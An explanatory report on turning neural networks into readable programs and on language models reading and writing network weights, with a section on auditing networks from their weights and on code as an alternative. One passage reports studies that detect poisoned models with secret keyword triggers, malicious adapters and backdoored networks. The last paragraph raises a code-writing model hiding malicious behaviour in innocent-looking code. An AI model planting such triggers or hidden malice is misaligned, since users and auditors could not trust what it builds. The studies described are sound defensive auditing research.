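Another extracted program deals with brackets nested up to four deep. Attention averages over the text, so it supplies each symbol's share of the text instead of a count. The marker at the start of the text appears exactly once, which gives the program a unit to measure by. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 0.5 for opening brackets, 0.25 for closing brackets and 0.25 for the start marker. The program allows another opening bracket if

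opening share − closing share < 4 × start marker's share.

Here 0.25 is less than 1, so it does. The program allows a closing bracket when the opening share exceeds the closing share, and lets the text end when the two are equal. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse transformer compared a similar average with a fixed threshold and failed on long lists. This program's threshold shrinks as the text grows, so the rule still works.

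Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least one model worked on the longer inputs for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The researchers could extract short programs for all eight of those tasks and nine of those languages. They could not extract programs for the three tasks and three languages where no model worked on the longer inputs. Models that had learned a general method were evidently easier to turn into programs.

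An extraction counts as successful if the program's output matches the model's at every position on at least 90% of inputs. A short program that passes may therefore differ from the model on up to one input in ten. The equivalence theorem applies to the long program, which nobody could read. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, though parts of a model might.

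*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network to make extraction easier. Its Discrete Transformer stores separate numbers instead of vectors in which features overlap. The attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small sub-networks each combine a few numbers, usually two. At first each part reads a blend of many numbers, but training gradually narrows this blend until the part reads only the numbers it needs.

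A program then tests whether each head follows a simple rule, such as copying from a fixed distance back or copying the largest of the last few values. For the sub-networks, symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits each one's behaviour. In one task, the model had to report whether the last two bits differed. The extracted program fetched the previous bit and combined it with the current one using an arithmetic form of XOR. One such form, a + b − 2ab, gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

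Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to those of an earlier method for another type of network, and their method also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values. But the formulas are fitted to recorded examples, so a good fit does not guarantee that they hold for other examples. The method also requires a specially built network, so a tester cannot apply it to one already trained in the usual way.

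### Programs in place of attention heads

Researchers have so far replaced only parts of larger language models with programs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, recorded how strongly each attention head attends to each token in simple children's stories. They gave a summary of the pattern to a language model, which wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text alone. Producing 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, cost about $150.

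They scored each program by how much its pattern overlapped with the real one:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights).

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is (0.8 + 0)/(1 + 0.2), or 67%.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the real patterns in three language models with the programs, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and a 16% rise would bring it to 11.6.

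Some of these heads did little anyway, and many attend mainly to the first token of the text. In TinyLlama, switching heads off did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter had been removed or replaced. In GPT-2 and Llama 3B, using programs did less harm than switching heads off at every level tested, so the programs were reproducing some of the heads' useful behaviour.

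Even a perfectly matching program would explain only part of a head, because it specifies which tokens the head attends to, while learned weights still determine what information the head passes on. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for a different head. The programs seem to describe a few common patterns, such as attending to the first token, better than they describe what distinguishes individual heads.

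### Networks that a language model wrote

In November 2026 Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small networks directly. They drew wide attention with claims such as improving a language model's mathematics by editing 0.016% of its weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, pointed out that the experiments gave Astra very different kinds of help:

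| Task for Astra | Could use Python | Could run the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | no | no | 4 of 4 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a car in a simulator | no | no, but had a record of one failure | success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three small video games | no | no | beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | yes | up to 50 times | beat trained networks |
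| Find which language model flatters its users | yes | no | failed |
| Improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B | yes | 50 times | score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Only the first three tasks in the table were done without tools. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, repeated some of the experiments within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) also reports a critic's finding that the Qwen edit mostly stopped the model from repeating itself and did not make it better at mathematics.

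Astra received the rules and source code of Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wrote all 20,486 weights of a network to play it in a single reply. That network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because other researchers have trained networks to score about 679 on the game, though possibly with different scoring. On the two other games, the networks trained for 500 million steps beat Astra's.

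In the Turing Institute's runs, Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Goworek and colleagues also had Astra write networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game that exist nowhere else. The new networks averaged 515 on both versions, while a network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either. Astra was therefore not reproducing a network it had already seen.

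Only 815 of the weights in the original Breakout network are not zero. Many of these are in the hundreds, so the neurons behave like switches. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's rules to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, and asked each to translate the network into Python. Neither was allowed to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In outline, they work like this:

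```
target = column where the ball will land, after any bounces
if target is left of the paddle:   move left
if target is right of the paddle:  move right
otherwise:                         stay
```

Nothing in the network depends on where the bricks are. Astra's own description of its design matched this reading.

The result is impressive, but the two models were recovering a strategy that Astra had worked out and encoded in the network's weights. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that could not write a strong Breakout network, decompiled this one correctly. An ordinary trained network is not built from a plan like this, and it uses nearly all its weights.

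If the plan already exists, it is usually better to write it as code. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested nine language models on 20 unpublished games and scored the networks and programs they wrote on levels the models had not seen. With a fixed network design, the best model's networks solved 56% of attempts, while Python programs by the four strongest models solved 97% to 100%. When those four models could design their own networks, the networks solved 68% to 90%. Lehmann describes these networks as "programs in network form", since 93% of their numbers were exactly zero and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. Further training did not improve the written networks and usually ruined them.

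Handwritten digits are a harder test because nobody has a short list of rules for recognising them. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write digit networks without seeing any images, and these got 49.6% of test images right on average. With access to example images, training a network of the same design gives 96.7%, and comparing each test image with the average image of every digit gives 82.0%. Astra designed its networks to detect strokes, loops and other shapes that a person might list. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build a digit network with feedback on its errors, and found that it also used hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

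### Reading networks that came from training

Testers mostly need to understand networks whose workings nobody designed. In the Turing Institute's replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 named the game correctly for every trained game network, but could only guess when the weights were shuffled. However, Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to draw a map of the first layer from which a person can recognise most of the games. Each weight in that layer belongs to a particular square of the board and a labelled kind of object, such as an obstacle. If no obstacle ever appears on a square during training, the weights for obstacles there receive no gradient and stay small, so the map roughly shows where things appear in the game.

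To test whether Astra could recover more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player hits moles that pop up in nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game each time, but gave the wrong action for hitting a mole. In another, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but called the game Frogger and did not identify the ship as the source of the shots. An auditor would need to know what actions do as well as where objects are.

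*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion with image classifiers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 about 125,000 weights as text, with no tools and no class names. Some of the model's arithmetic was surprisingly good. For instance, it inferred from stored averages that training had stopped after about three updates. But it mistook a network that was 99.57% accurate on satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

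In another test, Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The language model still found that the outputs fell into two groups, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, apparently from memory, and misidentified every pair it interpreted. Ahmed tested one language model, mostly with single runs, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. The experiments show that a correct guess about a famous data set can easily look like understanding, but they don't rule out that a model with better tools would succeed.

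The Turing Institute also tested audits from weights alone. Astra received the weights of two small language models, one of which had been trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. It identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was mixed in throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it was added at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. Astra also identified the malicious one of two adapters (small sets of weights that alter a model's behaviour) in 23 of 32 cases. It never found a secret keyword or described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did. For the model poisoned at the end, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

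Special training can help a language model read weights better. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one to read the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Its score stalled at 45% when it had to work out the effect of several layers at once, and it could have scored that much while ignoring most of the weights. When the model read one weight matrix at a time and ordinary code combined the steps, together they predicted the transformers' outputs with 99% accuracy. This fits Ahmed's finding that reading single layers is much easier than tracing a calculation through all of them.

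Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to answer questions about harmless oddities in weights, such as neurons that never activate, and tested it on backdoors it had not been trained on. The probability that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one was 93% for a standard kind of backdoor and 81% for a mixture that included well-hidden ones. Guessing would give 50%. On the standard kind, the reader could catch 94% of backdoored networks if it also flagged 20% of clean ones. If 10 networks in 1,000 had backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean networks. The reader could help an auditor decide which networks to inspect first, but it detects unusual weights without explaining how the backdoor works.

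In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write its own analysis programs, which is closer to how an engineer would work. Astra passed 83% of 1,461 tests of building, repairing and analysing small networks, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved networks whose weights came from training, and most of those tests also depended on real data that Astra could not see. In any case, reading the weights of a small network with named inputs may reveal little more than querying it does, as in the audit of the stroke models.

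### Matching tested cases and proving equivalence

A program that agreed with a network in every test may still disagree with it elsewhere. If the 49,189 Breakout states were independent random samples from ordinary play, the 3/n upper bound on the rate of disagreement would be about 0.006%. But states from the same game resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than this, and it doesn't cover states that ordinary play never reaches.

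Proving that the program and the network are equivalent requires showing that they agree on every input in a stated set. With the bricks included, Breakout has far too many states to try, because 30 bricks alone can be present or absent in over a billion ways. Inspecting the weights may make an exhaustive test possible. If the tester confirms from them that the network uses only the ball, its trail and the paddle, there are at most 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 combinations, and a computer could try them all.

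A proof still applies only to the inputs it covers. The earlier network that compares two inputs, a and b, adds up four neurons and returns "different" if the total is above 0.5. Checking four cases proves that it is equivalent to the program `a != b` for inputs of 0 or 1. But for a = 0.2 and b = 0, the total is 0.4, so the network returns "same" while the program returns "different".

For continuous inputs, a tester can combine the network and the program into one calculation of the difference between their outputs, then use interval bounds and case-splitting to show that the difference stays below some limit. In a similar task in Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark, Astra must decide whether two networks agree on a whole range of inputs, and supply either an input where they differ or a certificate of agreement. A program can check the certificate, so the tester doesn't need to trust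 Astra. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) mentions a study that used model checking, which examines every state a system can reach, to verify networks written by a language model.

How much equivalence matters depends on which one the engineers deploy, the program or the network. If they keep the network, a proof about the program is certain to hold for the network only if the two are equivalent. If they deploy the program, as with VIPER's trees, they can test it directly against the specification, and it doesn't have to match the network, which may itself be wrong.

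### Writing the module as code from the start

Developers who care only about a program's behaviour may not need to train a network first. Under constructability, a 2024 proposal, language models would build AI systems as ordinary code, one small change at a time. People and other programs would review each change before accepting it, much as software teams already do. Small networks could still do limited jobs within the system, such as recognising one shape.

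Turning learned behaviour into readable programs would allow testers to use most of the methods that work poorly on networks. Each function could have its own specification and tests. Branch coverage would show which rules no test had reached, and a reviewer could ask why a particular line was there. Lehmann's results suggest that the approach is already practical for some tasks, because the strongest models' programs played the unpublished games almost perfectly.

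Those games had exact rules, and the models could read their source code. Perception is much harder because no one knows a short program for it. An early prototype of constructability recognised one kind of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals. It was about 76% accurate on a set where guessing would give 50%, while a single small network trained directly on the photographs reached 92%. Astra's digit networks had a similar weakness. Both experiments were small, so a better program may exist, but it would probably need many special cases for unusual handwriting or half-hidden petals.

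Supporters of constructability point to Stockfish, a chess program that was superhuman before it contained any neural network. It gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length, enough to score about 98% against its earlier version. Yet in 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, because the program played better with it, and they later removed the hand-written rules for doing so. Chess also has an exact test of success, which is whether a change wins more games.

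Code can also become too long for people to review. In the flower prototype, the description of what to look for grew steadily as the researchers added images. At one new rule for every ten images, a million images would require 100,000 rules. Dividing the rules into modules would help only if each module had a clear purpose. A language model could do much of the reviewing, though it might miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

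A more serious problem arises if the model writing the code might be hiding something. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write code that looked innocent but did something malicious, and many of the entries would have fooled a careful reader. Strict coding rules make this harder. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory forbids recursion in its flight software and requires a provable limit on how many times nearly every loop can repeat, so that automatic tools can check more of the program. These tools can establish that a program always finishes and never reads the wrong part of memory, but not that it recognises pedestrians, because there is still no exact specification for that task.
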